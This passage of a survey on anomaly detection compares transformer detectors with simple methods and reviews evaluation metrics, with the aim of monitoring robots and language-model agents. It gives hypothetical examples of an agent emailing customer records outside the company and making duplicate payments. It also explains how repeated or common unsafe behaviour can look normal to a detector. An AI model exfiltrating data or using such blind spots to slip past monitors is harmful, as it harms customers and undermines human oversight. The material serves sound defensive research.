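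Transformer detectors need much more computation than Isolation Forest. Anomaly Transformer has three layers and represents each reading as 512 numbers. For a window of 100 readings, producing the queries, keys and values and applying attention takes about 270 million multiplications, or 2.7 million per reading. A graphics card can do this quickly, but a small processor on a robot might be too slow, especially if the detector rescored the whole window after every new reading. Training is less of an obstacle for small models. On a consumer graphics card, TranAD took between 0.84 and 116 seconds for each pass through its training data.

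## What transformer detectors miss

Using a transformer is worthwhile only if it finds faults that a detector requiring less computation would miss. Most transformer detectors for sensor data assume that anomalies produce larger errors than normal data, which *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* describes as a fundamental assumption. In practice, anomalies and normal data sometimes produce errors of about the same size.

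### Models that rebuild faults too well

A flexible model can learn to copy its input, whether or not the input is normal. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method, shows why this is a problem. PCA finds the directions in which the training data varies most, then rebuilds each reading using only the first few of them. Suppose a robot joint's current and torque, in suitable units, are always equal when the joint works properly. The training readings are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), all equally common, and a faulty joint gives (3, 1). The reconstruction error depends on how many directions the model keeps:

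| Directions kept | Error on the normal reading (4, 4) | Error on the faulty reading (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

If PCA keeps no directions, it replaces every reading with the average, (2, 2), and the normal reading has a larger error than the faulty one. If it keeps two, it reproduces every reading exactly, so the fault produces no error.

*SCAN* (2026) describes the same trade-off in neural networks. A model with too much capacity reconstructs simple anomalies and so misses them, while one with too little fails to reconstruct complex normal data and raises false alarms. *GT-PSSM* (2026) explains that a closer fit to the training data can therefore make detection worse. But when the *GT-PSSM* model was checked every five passes through the training data, a closer fit was associated with better detection.

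Pretrained models are especially prone to copying anomalies because their training covers many patterns. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, show that these models reconstruct or forecast most abnormal readings accurately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models*, found that this often happens in data with strong low-frequency components, or slow changes. For example, a smooth rise in a motor's temperature is easy to reconstruct whether or not the motor should be heating up. Pretraining doesn't prevent false alarms either. Lan and colleagues illustrate how a reconstruction model can fail on a complex normal pattern absent from its training data.

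Zhou and colleagues try to fix the problem with a few normal examples from the monitored machine. The pretrained model turns each short segment of the recording into a list of numbers, z. Their method finds the main directions v along which z varies in the normal examples, and adjusts z along each direction:

z′ = z + βv(α − v·z).

Here v·z is the segment's current position along v, α is a target position, and β is the strength of the adjustment. A small trained layer calculates α and β for each segment. If v·z is 0.9, α is 0.4 and β is 1, the new position is 0.4. The method then blends the adjusted result with the model's original output. This pulls the reconstruction towards normal behaviour and increases the error on anomalies. The method improved detection for several types of pretrained model, but it loses part of their main advantage of needing no data from the machine.

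### Faults in the training data

Even a well-chosen model can learn to rebuild faults if its training data contain them. Suppose 5% of the joint's training readings are faulty, half of them (3, 1) and half (1, 3). These readings vary in the direction in which normal readings don't vary, and they account for about 2.6% of the total variance. An engineer who kept enough directions to cover 99% of the variance would keep both, and the error on these faults would fall to zero. If only 1% of the readings were faulty, they would account for 0.5% of the variance, and one direction would be enough to cover 99%.

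Anomalies in training data also affect deep networks. *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025) explains that reconstruction models trained on such data overgeneralise because they treat all of it as normal.

A model that predicts events can similarly miss bad behaviour that is common in its training data. Suppose that in some training runs, an agent reads a customer's record and then emails it to someone outside the company. A perfectly trained model gives that email a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If the agent did this 1 time in 10,000, the surprisal is 9.2, and at 1 time in 100 it falls to 4.6. At 1 time in 4, it is 1.4, the same as for a routine choice among four equally likely actions. A larger model trained on more of the same data would not help, because 1 in 4 is the correct frequency.

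### Faults longer than the window

A detector that uses a fixed window cannot relate events that never appear in the same window. For example, an agent might pay a refund at step 5 of a long run and pay it again at step 250. Each payment is ordinary on its own, and no 100-step window contains both.

Long faults in sensor data can also be hard for pretrained forecasting models to detect. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 labelled recordings from 40 datasets. The pretrained forecasting models it tested used at most the previous 150 readings, but anomalies in the single-signal test recordings lasted 321 readings on average. The pretrained models TimesFM and Chronos ranked first and third on recordings with brief anomalies, but statistical methods did best on recordings with longer ones. Liu and Paparrizos attribute this mostly to the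 pretrained models' short input window. Their explanation fits the earlier water treatment test, in which TimesFM's forecast error almost vanished once the fault filled its window.

A longer window requires more computation, and *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) argues that attention across a long sequence can also dilute local patterns. Readings usually depend strongly on their immediate neighbours and only weakly on distant ones, especially around an anomaly, but attention has no built-in preference for nearby readings.

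### Unsafe behaviour that repeats

A longer window can also make a repeated fault look normal, because it gives the model more earlier repeats from which to predict the next one. Suppose an agent repeatedly submits the same payment, and the detector predicts each action from the ones before it. In an invented example, the model might give the first repeat a probability of 0.02, the next 0.30, then 0.80, and 0.95 from then on. The surprisals are 3.91, 1.20, 0.22 and 0.05. The mean surprisal of the repeats falls from 1.35 after four of them to 0.31 after twenty, so the agent's behaviour looks more normal as it makes more duplicate payments. The maximum stays at 3.91, but that helps only if the first repeat is still among the actions the detector scores.

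The evidence for this weakness is mostly indirect. TimeRCD, described earlier, is designed to treat the dominant pattern in a recording as normal, but Lan and colleagues illustrate this with simple waveforms rather than unsafe behaviour.

Repeats of a fault matter less if they are far apart. If a fault recurs every 1,000 events, a model that no longer updates and has a window of 100 events will give the tenth occurrence as high an anomaly score as the first. This may help explain a result in TSB-AD. After further training on the start of each recording, MOMENT, a pretrained transformer, did comparatively well on recordings with several anomalies, while Matrix Profile did better on those with only one. Matrix Profile flags the segment that differs most from its nearest match elsewhere in the recording, so it can miss a repeated fault because the occurrences match each other.

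Updating a detector can remove this protection, as it can for an online Isolation Forest. Park and Kang suggest that their detector could adapt to gradual change by adding recent normal data to its memory and discarding old data, but data from an unnoticed fault could enter the memory in the same way.

### Transformers against simple methods in 2024

Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series* that researchers turned to neural networks partly because older methods tend to do worse as the number of signals grows. But in their own tests, they found that the older methods were still relevant.

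In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared published neural networks with simple methods on data from a water treatment plant (SWaT), a water distribution system (WADI) and 28 servers (SMD). They calculated F1 without using point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole anomalous segment if it flags any point in it. Each method used the threshold that worked best for it on the test data.

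| Method | SWaT, 51 signals | WADI, 127 signals | SMD, 38 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.572 |
| Distance to nearest training reading | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.463 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 | 0.457 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| One basic transformer block | 0.787 | 0.289 | 0.489 |
| Random guessing | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

Sarfraz and colleagues found that PCA had the highest F1 of all the methods they tested on each dataset, although it processed every reading separately and so ignored their order. On SWaT, TranAD had a slightly higher AUPRC than PCA, 0.764 compared with 0.744. They also warn that SWaT is too flawed to use as a benchmark.

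Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a one-layer linear model to imitate each network's output. The imitation of TranAD had an F1 of 0.800 on SWaT, compared with the original's 0.799, and 0.572 on a version of WADI with 112 signals, compared with 0.511. TranAD's complexity therefore added nothing on these datasets, though it might on others. The methods largely agreed on which anomalies they detected and which they missed, so the data may contain mostly very easy and very hard cases. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) describes a similar earlier surprise in forecasting research, where a one-layer linear model outperformed sophisticated transformers on long-range forecasts.

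Liu and Paparrizos tested 40 methods on a much wider range of data and tuned each one on separate recordings. Their main measure was VUS-PR, a version of AUPRC that allows for small errors in where an anomaly starts and ends. Of the 32 methods ranked on single-signal recordings, PCA applied to windows came first with 0.42, TranAD came 22nd with 0.26, and Anomaly Transformer came last with 0.12. Of the 23 ranked on recordings with several signals, a convolutional network (which slides small learned filters along the recording), a recurrent network and PCA took the top three places, all with about 0.31. TranAD came 21st with 0.18, and Anomaly Transformer was last again.

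Isolation Forest beat both transformers in both rankings, scoring 0.30 and 0.20. Its score on single-signal recordings fell to 0.22 when it was given windows instead of single readings, whereas PCA scored highest with windows. This is probably because each cut in a standard forest uses only one column, while PCA can combine all the readings in a window.

### The same benchmark in 2026

Park and Kang used TSB-AD, again without point adjustment, to test newer transformers and their own detector, PaAno. PaAno cuts a recording into short overlapping patches, and a small convolutional network converts each patch into an embedding. The network learns to place a patch close to a slightly shifted copy of itself and far from a very different patch. The detector stores about a tenth of the normal embeddings, chosen to represent the rest. It scores a new patch by its average distance from the three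 nearest stored embeddings, and scores a reading by averaging the scores of all the patches that contain it.

The table gives mean VUS-PR. The figures for Isolation Forest and TranAD come from Liu and Paparrizos, and the others from Park and Kang.

| Method | Type | One signal | Several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaAno | Small convolutional network | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| KAN-AD | Small neural network | 0.40 | 0.40 |
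| PCA | Linear | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MOMENT, with further training | Pretrained transformer | 0.39 | Not tested |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Isolation Forest | Random trees | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| TranAD | Transformer | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The newer transformers do much better than the older ones. On recordings with several signals, iTransformer and PatchTST perform almost as well as PCA, but both do much worse than PaAno. PaAno is also faster than most of these transformers. On single-signal recordings it took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for iTransformer, 44 for MOMENT and 1.5 for PCA.

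Rescaling data to a standard mean and variance can help a detector, which complicates one explanation of why pretrained models fail. Kim and colleagues blame part of the problem on rescaling each window, which improves forecasts but discards information that a detector needs. PaAno rescales every patch, and when Park and Kang removed this step, VUS-PR fell from 0.53 to 0.45 on single-signal recordings and from 0.43 to 0.33 on the others. Whether rescaling helps probably depends on whether a change in the signal's level indicates a fault. Rescaling prevents false alarms when a sensor's baseline drifts harmlessly, but it can also hide a real fault, such as the doubled joint torque described earlier.

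The benchmark is a limited guide to autonomous systems. According to *PaAno+* (2026), which adds attention between signals, the training part of each recording contains only normal data, so the rankings don't show how well each method copes with anomalies in its training data. A good average ranking also doesn't guarantee good results on a particular machine. One TSB-AD dataset, Genesis, comes from a machine that picks up objects and puts them down. In Liu and Paparrizos's tests, a method that groups similar windows into clusters scored 0.89 on it, while no other method scored above 0.22 and PCA scored 0.02. Genesis is a single recording with three anomalies, so this result doesn't show that clustering is best for robots in general.

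### The case for transformers and pretrained models

Two 2026 papers appear to reach conflicting results on pretrained models. Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested five families, including MOMENT, Chronos and TimesFM. None performed significantly differently from the variance within a moving window or the squared difference between readings, each of which takes one line of code to compute. A forecast that stays close to the last reading would produce much the same score as the squared difference. Park and Yoon (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adaptation Strategies for Time Series Foundation Models*, found that pretrained models outperformed detectors trained for a specific task, with notable gains in VUS-PR.

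Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Many detectors trained for a specific task do worse than simple methods, so a pretrained model can beat them without beating a one-line formula. Kim and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed both statistical and deep-learning methods on 40 datasets. However, it combines a pretrained model with a statistical one, weighting them according to the complexity of the data, and restores the mean and variance that rescaling removes. Its success is better evidence for using a pretrained model as one part of a detector than for using the model's errors alone.

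The best argument for pretrained models is that they can work on a new machine immediately. Without further training, MOMENT scored 0.38 on the single-signal recordings in TSB-AD, ranking sixth out of 32. But its pretraining data included anomaly detection datasets, which may have contained some of the test recordings. It scored only 0.12 on recordings that its developers had kept out of pretraining. The score of KShapeAD, a clustering method, fell much less, from 0.40 to 0.32, so harder recordings probably explain only part of MOMENT's decline.

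TimeRCD avoids this problem because its training recordings were artificial. Lan and colleagues report that, without further training, it outperformed other pretrained models in most tests and was competitive with detectors trained on each dataset. This is probably the best evidence that a transformer can be useful on a machine with no training data. Zhou and colleagues caution that models trained on poor artificial anomalies may not recognise real ones.

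The case for using order and context is stronger for logs than for sensor readings. TSB-AD contains only numerical recordings, so PCA's success there is weak evidence about agents whose behaviour stream is mostly text. On the Thunderbird supercomputer logs described earlier, a transformer that processed the messages in order did better than a tuned Isolation Forest that received only message counts. Some of that gap may come from the messages' wording rather than their order, since the forest had access to neither.

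## How detectors are measured when unsafe events are rare

Benchmark rankings show which detector did better on a set of recordings, but an operator also needs to know what share of alarms will be correct. That share depends on both the detector and the base rate of unsafe runs. Suppose a fleet completes a million runs, 1 in 10,000 of them unsafe, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 of the 100 unsafe runs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

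Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Better recall hardly helps here. Catching all 100 unsafe runs would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be right at its current recall, the detector could produce only 90 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

People often commit the base-rate fallacy by ignoring the base rate when they judge such figures. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to network intrusion detection. Its example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that leave ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At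 a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right.

Axelsson compared this target with published test results and found that every anomaly detector had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. Those detectors date from the 1990s, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson found no such experiments on intrusion detection.

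### Why AUROC hides the problem

The table applies the same detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, to a million runs at four base rates.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row because AUROC compares one random unsafe run with one random safe run, so the number of safe runs doesn't affect it. These two rates alone guarantee that it is at least 0.89. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

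A precision-recall curve shows the problem, because every false alarm lowers precision. For a random ranking, the area under this curve (AUPRC) is about equal to the base rate, so it would be 0.0001 in the last row, while the AUROC would be 0.5 in every row. An AUPRC of 0.3 would therefore be excellent at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 but worse than chance at 1 in 2.

Benchmarks usually contain far more anomalies than a working system does. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports that anomalies fill between 2.1% and 10% of a typical recording in five widely used collections. At 10%, the detector in the table would have a precision of 91%. Operators can use the formula to convert a benchmark precision to their own base rate, but only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the benchmark.

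### Point adjustment

Sensor benchmarks usually label every reading, and one fault can cover thousands of them. Doshi and colleagues point out that once a detector has raised an alarm for a fault, it makes little practical difference whether it also flags the remaining readings. Point adjustment, which became common after 2018, tries to account for this by crediting the detector with every reading in an anomalous segment if it flags at least one. The evaluator still calculates precision, recall and F1 reading by reading.

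Point adjustment greatly inflates scores when anomalous segments are long. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, including one anomaly of 300 steps, and a detector flags 1% of steps at random. On average, it flags 3 anomalous steps and 97 normal ones, so precision is 0.03, recall is 0.01 and F1 is 0.015. But the chance that at least one flag lands in the anomaly is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.95. When that happens, point adjustment counts all 300 anomalous steps as detected and leaves the 97 false flags unchanged. Precision rises to 0.76, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86.

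Doshi and colleagues derived formulas for any set of segments. If segment i has Mᵢ readings, there are N normal readings, and the detector flags each reading with probability p, the expected number of correct readings after adjustment is

T = Σ Mᵢ[1 − (1 − p)^Mᵢ].

Precision is roughly T/(T + Np), and recall is T/ΣMᵢ. By these formulas, splitting the 300 anomalous steps into ten segments of 30 would reduce the random detector's F1 to about 0.33, because it would hit only a quarter of the segments.

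Popular benchmarks contain some very long segments. When Doshi and colleagues flagged 1% of readings at random, they got a higher adjusted F1 than Anomaly Transformer on four of five datasets.

| Dataset | Random alarms | Anomaly Transformer | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMD (servers) | 0.934 | 0.923 | 0.536 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.965 | 0.936 | 0.665 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.555 |
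| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.470 |
| PSM (servers) | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.835 |

These figures show that a point-adjusted F1 above 0.9 is not evidence that a detector is better than random guessing. However, Anomaly Transformer easily beat random guessing when Sarfraz and colleagues tested it without point adjustment.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, drew the same conclusion from theory and experiments. They also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment, which is another reason, besides the scoring rule, to doubt the reported progress.

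Some researchers still report the adjusted score. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) includes it among three "widely adopted metrics", with a warning that it can overestimate performance. In *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), Zhong, Yu and colleagues strongly advise against relying on it.

### The replacements

Kim, Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter rule called PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. In the example, the random detector flags about 1% of the anomaly, so with K set to 20 it gets no adjustment and its F1 stays at 0.015. To avoid choosing one value of K, *Detecting the Undetectable* calculates F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and takes the area under the curve. But a detector that raises one prompt, correct alarm and then stops also gets almost no credit, although one alarm may be all an operator needs.

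Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, instead score each anomalous event as a unit:

recall for one event = α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap.

Recall for an event is a weighted average of two scores, existence and overlap, where α is the weight on existence. Existence is 1 if the detector flagged any part of the event and 0 otherwise. Overlap depends on how much of the event it flagged, which part, and whether it raised one alarm or several. If α is 0.5, all steps count equally, and the detector flags the first 60 steps of a 300-step fault in one alarm, recall is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If early steps count for more, with weights falling steadily from 300 for the first step to 1 for the last, recall is 0.68.

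The weights let engineers adapt the score to the application. Tatbul and colleagues suggest favouring early detection where a fast response is critical, and late detection where the response is irreversible, such as firing a missile. For hard braking in an autonomous vehicle, they suggest favouring the middle, since braking too early startles passengers and too late may cause a collision. But two teams that use different weights will get different scores for the same alarms.

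Range-based precision is also easy to manipulate, because it averages over the detector's alarms. With one correct alarm and nine false ones, precision is 0.10. If the detector split the correct alarm into 91 short ones inside the same fault, precision would be 91/100, or 0.91. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, show that an artificial detector can exploit this weakness to get high precision and high recall.

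Their alternative, affiliation, measures distances in time. It divides the recording into zones, each containing the moments closest to one true event. Within a zone, precision depends on the average distance from the flagged moments to the event, and recall depends on the average distance from the event to the flagged moments. In one of their examples, 80% of the flagged time lies inside the event and the rest is 90 seconds away on average, so the average distance used for precision is 0.2 × 90 = 18 seconds. Whether 18 seconds is good depends on the length of the zone, so the method converts each distance into the probability that a randomly placed moment would be at least as far away.

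Affiliation needs no tuning, but it gives fairly high scores to random flags. Its precision compares the flags' distance from the event with that of random placement, so flags scattered at random over a zone score around 0.5. Every part of the event will have some flag nearby, so recall approaches 1. These give an F1 of about 0.67, and Lyu measured a median of 0.68 for a single random score.

Volume under the surface (VUS) extends AUROC to VUS-ROC and AUPRC to VUS-PR. It surrounds each event with a buffer in which an alarm earns partial credit, calculates the area under the curve for a range of buffer widths, and averages the results. VUS-PR is the main measure in the TSB-AD benchmark.

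The buffer can cause VUS-PR to score an overlong alarm above a better-aligned one. *DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared five alarms for the same event, starting with the best-aligned and making each longer than the last. VUS-PR rose from 0.37 for the first to 0.51 for the third, then fell to 0.27 for the fifth. In another example, one detector covered much of a single event and missed the others, while a second, clearly better for safety, briefly flagged every event. Ordinary F1 favoured the first detector, 0.33 to 0.05, and VUS-PR barely distinguished them, at 0.14 and 0.13.

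Li and colleagues' own measure, DQE, gives those two detectors 0.20 and 1.00. It separately scores whether the detector caught each event, how good its near misses were, and how many distant false alarms it raised and how scattered they were, and it combines the results over all thresholds. The examples support DQE well, although Li and colleagues chose them.

### A stress test of the replacements

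Most evidence for these measures comes from the people who proposed them. Lyu, who proposed none of them, tested twelve measures in July 2026 by trying to get high scores with detectors with no skill. The detectors' outputs were random noise, a random walk (a score that drifts up and down in small random steps), a constant, a single spike at a random time, or regular spikes. The main test used the 250 recordings in the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly.

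A measure failed on a recording if a detector without skill scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors, which included Isolation Forest and PCA. Lyu called a measure gameable if it failed on at least 25% of the recordings. The crucial variable was how many random attempts the tester made before reporting only the best one. The table shows the share of recordings on which each measure failed.

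| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

None of the replacement metrics could be gamed with a single attempt, so they fixed the most obvious fault of point adjustment. Affiliation could be gamed when the best of three attempts was counted. When the best of 41 was counted, it did worse than point-adjusted F1, which failed on about 76% of recordings.

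Anomaly scores generated by a random walk can reach a high AUROC by luck. Because the walk changes slowly, a short anomaly tends to get much the same score throughout, and that score may be high or low. If the AUROC were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, one attempt would average 0.5, but the best of ten would average 10/11, or 0.91. Luck raises AUPRC much less. Even with an AUROC of 0.91, about 9% of the normal readings score higher than the anomaly. The anomaly fills only 0.34% of a typical UCR recording, so a threshold low enough to flag it gives a precision below 4%.

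A realistic concern is that researchers may train a neural network repeatedly, from different random starting settings, and report the best result. Lyu argues that this would inflate the score of a partly skilled detector at least as much as that of one with no skill, but the test used only detectors with no skill.

The advantage of precision-recall measures mostly held on other benchmarks. With the best of 41 attempts, the affiliation measure failed on 85% of the SMAP recordings and 77% of the MSL ones, compared with 5% and 9% for VUS-PR. There were almost no failures on SMD, because the real detectors did well there. VUS-PR failed on 25% of NAB, a mixed collection of recordings, which was just enough to count as gameable. Lyu recommends reporting single-run scores or stating the number of runs, and preferring measures based on precision and recall.

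Zhong and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in October 2026. In their tests, AUPRC and range-based F1 often failed to separate good detectors from poor ones, while both versions of VUS and two modified affiliation measures worked better on long anomalies. Zhong had earlier helped propose those two affiliation measures, so that part of the result needs an independent check. VUS-PR does fairly well in both studies. Zhong and colleagues say no measure is reliable in every setting and recommend reporting several.

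The choice of measure can change which detector ranks best. In Lyu's test, the replacement measures differed on which of the six real detectors was best on 84% of the recordings, although their overall rankings were more similar.

### Faulty labels and thresholds chosen afterwards

Even a sound measure gives a misleading score if the test data is flawed. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) describes an earlier review of common benchmarks that found flaws in most of them. Some anomalies were so obvious that detecting them proved little, some labels were wrong, and some recordings had an unrealistic number of anomalies or had them mainly near the end. A detector whose anomaly scores rose as a recording went on could do well on recordings of that last kind. The UCR archive came out of that review.

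The start and end of an anomaly are often a matter of judgement. If a robot's gripper starts to slip at step 100 but the labeller notices it only at step 150, a correct alarm at step 120 counts as false. Sørbø and Ruocco add that people label inconsistently, and that there are so few events that adding or removing one can change a score substantially.

Labelling errors distort a detector's measured performance more when unsafe events are rare. Suppose 100 of a million runs are unsafe, and reviewers correctly identify all 100 but also mark 1 safe run in 1,000 as unsafe. About 1,100 runs are then labelled unsafe, about 1,000 of them wrongly. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 unsafe runs, so its measured recall would be about 9%.

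A score can also be too high because researchers chose the threshold after seeing which events were anomalies. Li and colleagues say researchers commonly pick the threshold that gives each detector its best result on each recording. If a recording has only one anomaly, an evaluator can always set the threshold just below the anomaly's highest score, so the detector always catches it. An operator, however, has to choose the threshold before the fault happens. Park and Kang argue that such tuning, together with point adjustment, has created an "illusion of effectiveness" for sophisticated methods.

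AUPRC and VUS-PR avoid the problem by covering many thresholds, but they don't test the rule that sets the threshold, which an operator also depends on. As Sørbø and Ruocco explain, a measure applied to the final alarms tests the detector and its threshold rule together, while one applied to the scores is meant to test the detector alone. A fixed rule can also treat detectors unequally. For example, one common rule raises an alarm when a score is more than n standard deviations above the mean. It can flag different readings depending on whether the score is a squared error or its square root, although both rank the readings in the same order.

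Precision at k may be more useful for an operator whose staff can check only k runs. It is the share of the k highest-scoring runs that are actually unsafe. It needs no threshold, but ranking a whole day's runs means waiting until the end of the day.

### Delay and false alarms per hour

An alarm is useful only if it arrives in time to prevent harm, and most of these measures take little account of that. Doshi and colleagues measure the average detection delay,

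ADD = (1/S) Σ (Tᵢ − τᵢ),

where S is the number of events, τᵢ is the time event i starts and Tᵢ is the time of the alarm. If no alarm comes within a maximum tolerable delay, δ, the event counts as having a delay of δ. With δ set to 30 seconds, delays of 2 and 4 seconds and one missed event give an average of 12 seconds. With δ set to 10 seconds, the average is 5.3. The limit should therefore come from the system, such as the time a robot arm takes to reach a person, and a report should state the number of missed events separately.

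Doshi and colleagues combine delay with alarm precision, the share of alarms raised within a time limit δ after an event starts. They plot alarm precision against the average delay divided by δ and use the area under the curve as the score. A detector scores close to 1 only if its alarms are both prompt and mostly right.

Other measures can give a high score to an alarm that comes too late. Lyu shifted the timing of otherwise accurate detections to see how much error each measure tolerated. Affiliation still gave near-top scores when the shift was four times the length of a typical anomaly. AUROC and VUS-ROC tolerated shifts of twice the typical anomaly length, and most of the other measures tolerated shifts of half that length. If a typical fault lasted two seconds, an alarm could be eight seconds late and still score well on affiliation.

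False alarms should also be reported per hour, a unit that operators can use. A detector that scores ten windows a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of 1 in 288,000. The hourly figure also makes detectors with different windows easier to compare. Axelsson treated every ten log records as one event, but noted that how much data should count as one decision is an open question.

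Counting flagged windows can still exaggerate the burden on staff. If the 36 false alarms come in three bursts of 12, staff may have to respond only three times. Li and colleagues show that metrics can also understate the burden. They compare two detectors with the same total duration of false alarms, one in fewer blocks and the other in many scattered pieces. Both detectors scored the same on F1, AUPRC, VUS-PR and affiliation, although the second would interrupt staff more often.

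### How little a few events prove

When unsafe events are rare, a test may contain only a few dozen. Suppose a detector catches all 30 unsafe events in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The test therefore can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that the detector misses nearly one event in ten. After n events without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/n.

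A detector has to catch 299 out of 299 unsafe events to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. If 1 in 10,000 runs is unsafe, a fleet would need about three million runs to produce that many events. The detector in the first section caught 16 of 20 unsafe runs, so the fleet operator could say with 95% confidence only that its recall was between about 56% and 94%.

These calculations assume that the events are independent and resemble those the detector will face later. Thirty repeats of one staged collision provide little evidence of how well it will detect other faults. Small samples also make comparisons between measures uncertain. In Lyu's test, VUS-PR's 9% failure rate on MSL is based on 2 failures in 22 recordings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%, which includes the 25% threshold for a gameable measure.

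False-positive rates are easier to establish because safe runs are plentiful. About 33,000 safe runs without a false alarm would show that the rate is below 0.009%. Operators can also estimate precision by investigating a sample of alarms.

Recall is much harder to measure in service, because someone has to find the unsafe runs that set off no alarm. In the example of a million runs, only 10 of the 989,911 runs without an alarm are unsafe. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain 0.01 unsafe runs on average, so operators would learn almost nothing about recall from finding none. They have to rely mostly on staged faults and known incidents.

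## Results on vehicles, robots and language-model agents

Operators rarely have labels for unsafe events on public roads, so driving studies usually judge a detector by hand-written rules or physical measures, such as the time left before a collision. Robots and software agents can repeat a task thousands of times, which lets researchers label each run or action as a success or a failure. These labels are more reliable, but a failed task is often harmless.

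### Rare moments in ordinary driving

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, applied Deep Isolation Forest to 100 hours of test drives on European public roads. The data in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* consists of about ten rows a second, with signals from the car itself and from software that detects lanes, other vehicles and a blinded camera. The team cut the recordings into 6-second windows, one starting every 3 seconds, and summarised each window with these features:

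| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Relative speed range | (Highest speed − lowest speed) / highest speed |
| Rain, sun glare and camera blur | Severe or normal, for each |
| Road surface | Dry, wet or snow-covered |
| Lane keeping | Good, bad or worst |
| Collision risk | From 0 to 1 |

The collision risk is (1/TTC) × max(0, (2.2 − d)/2.2), where TTC is the time to collision in seconds and d is the sideways distance to the other vehicle in metres. For a vehicle 1.5 seconds away and 1.1 metres to the side, the risk is 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.33.

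The team chose the relative speed range because braking from 30 to 10 km/h is more unusual than braking from 200 to 180 km/h. Both are changes of 20 km/h, but the feature is 0.67 for the first and 0.10 for the second. But it is 1, its maximum, whenever the car stops within the window, so a gentle stop at a red light gets the same value as an emergency stop.

Nobody had labelled the windows, so the team wrote rules for what should count as rare. The rules covered extreme changes in speed, odd combinations such as severe rain on a dry road, and risky events such as poor lane keeping in severe rain. The rules matched 550 windows, about 2% of the dataset. Of the 100 windows that Deep Isolation Forest scored highest, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for a standard Isolation Forest with the same number of trees.

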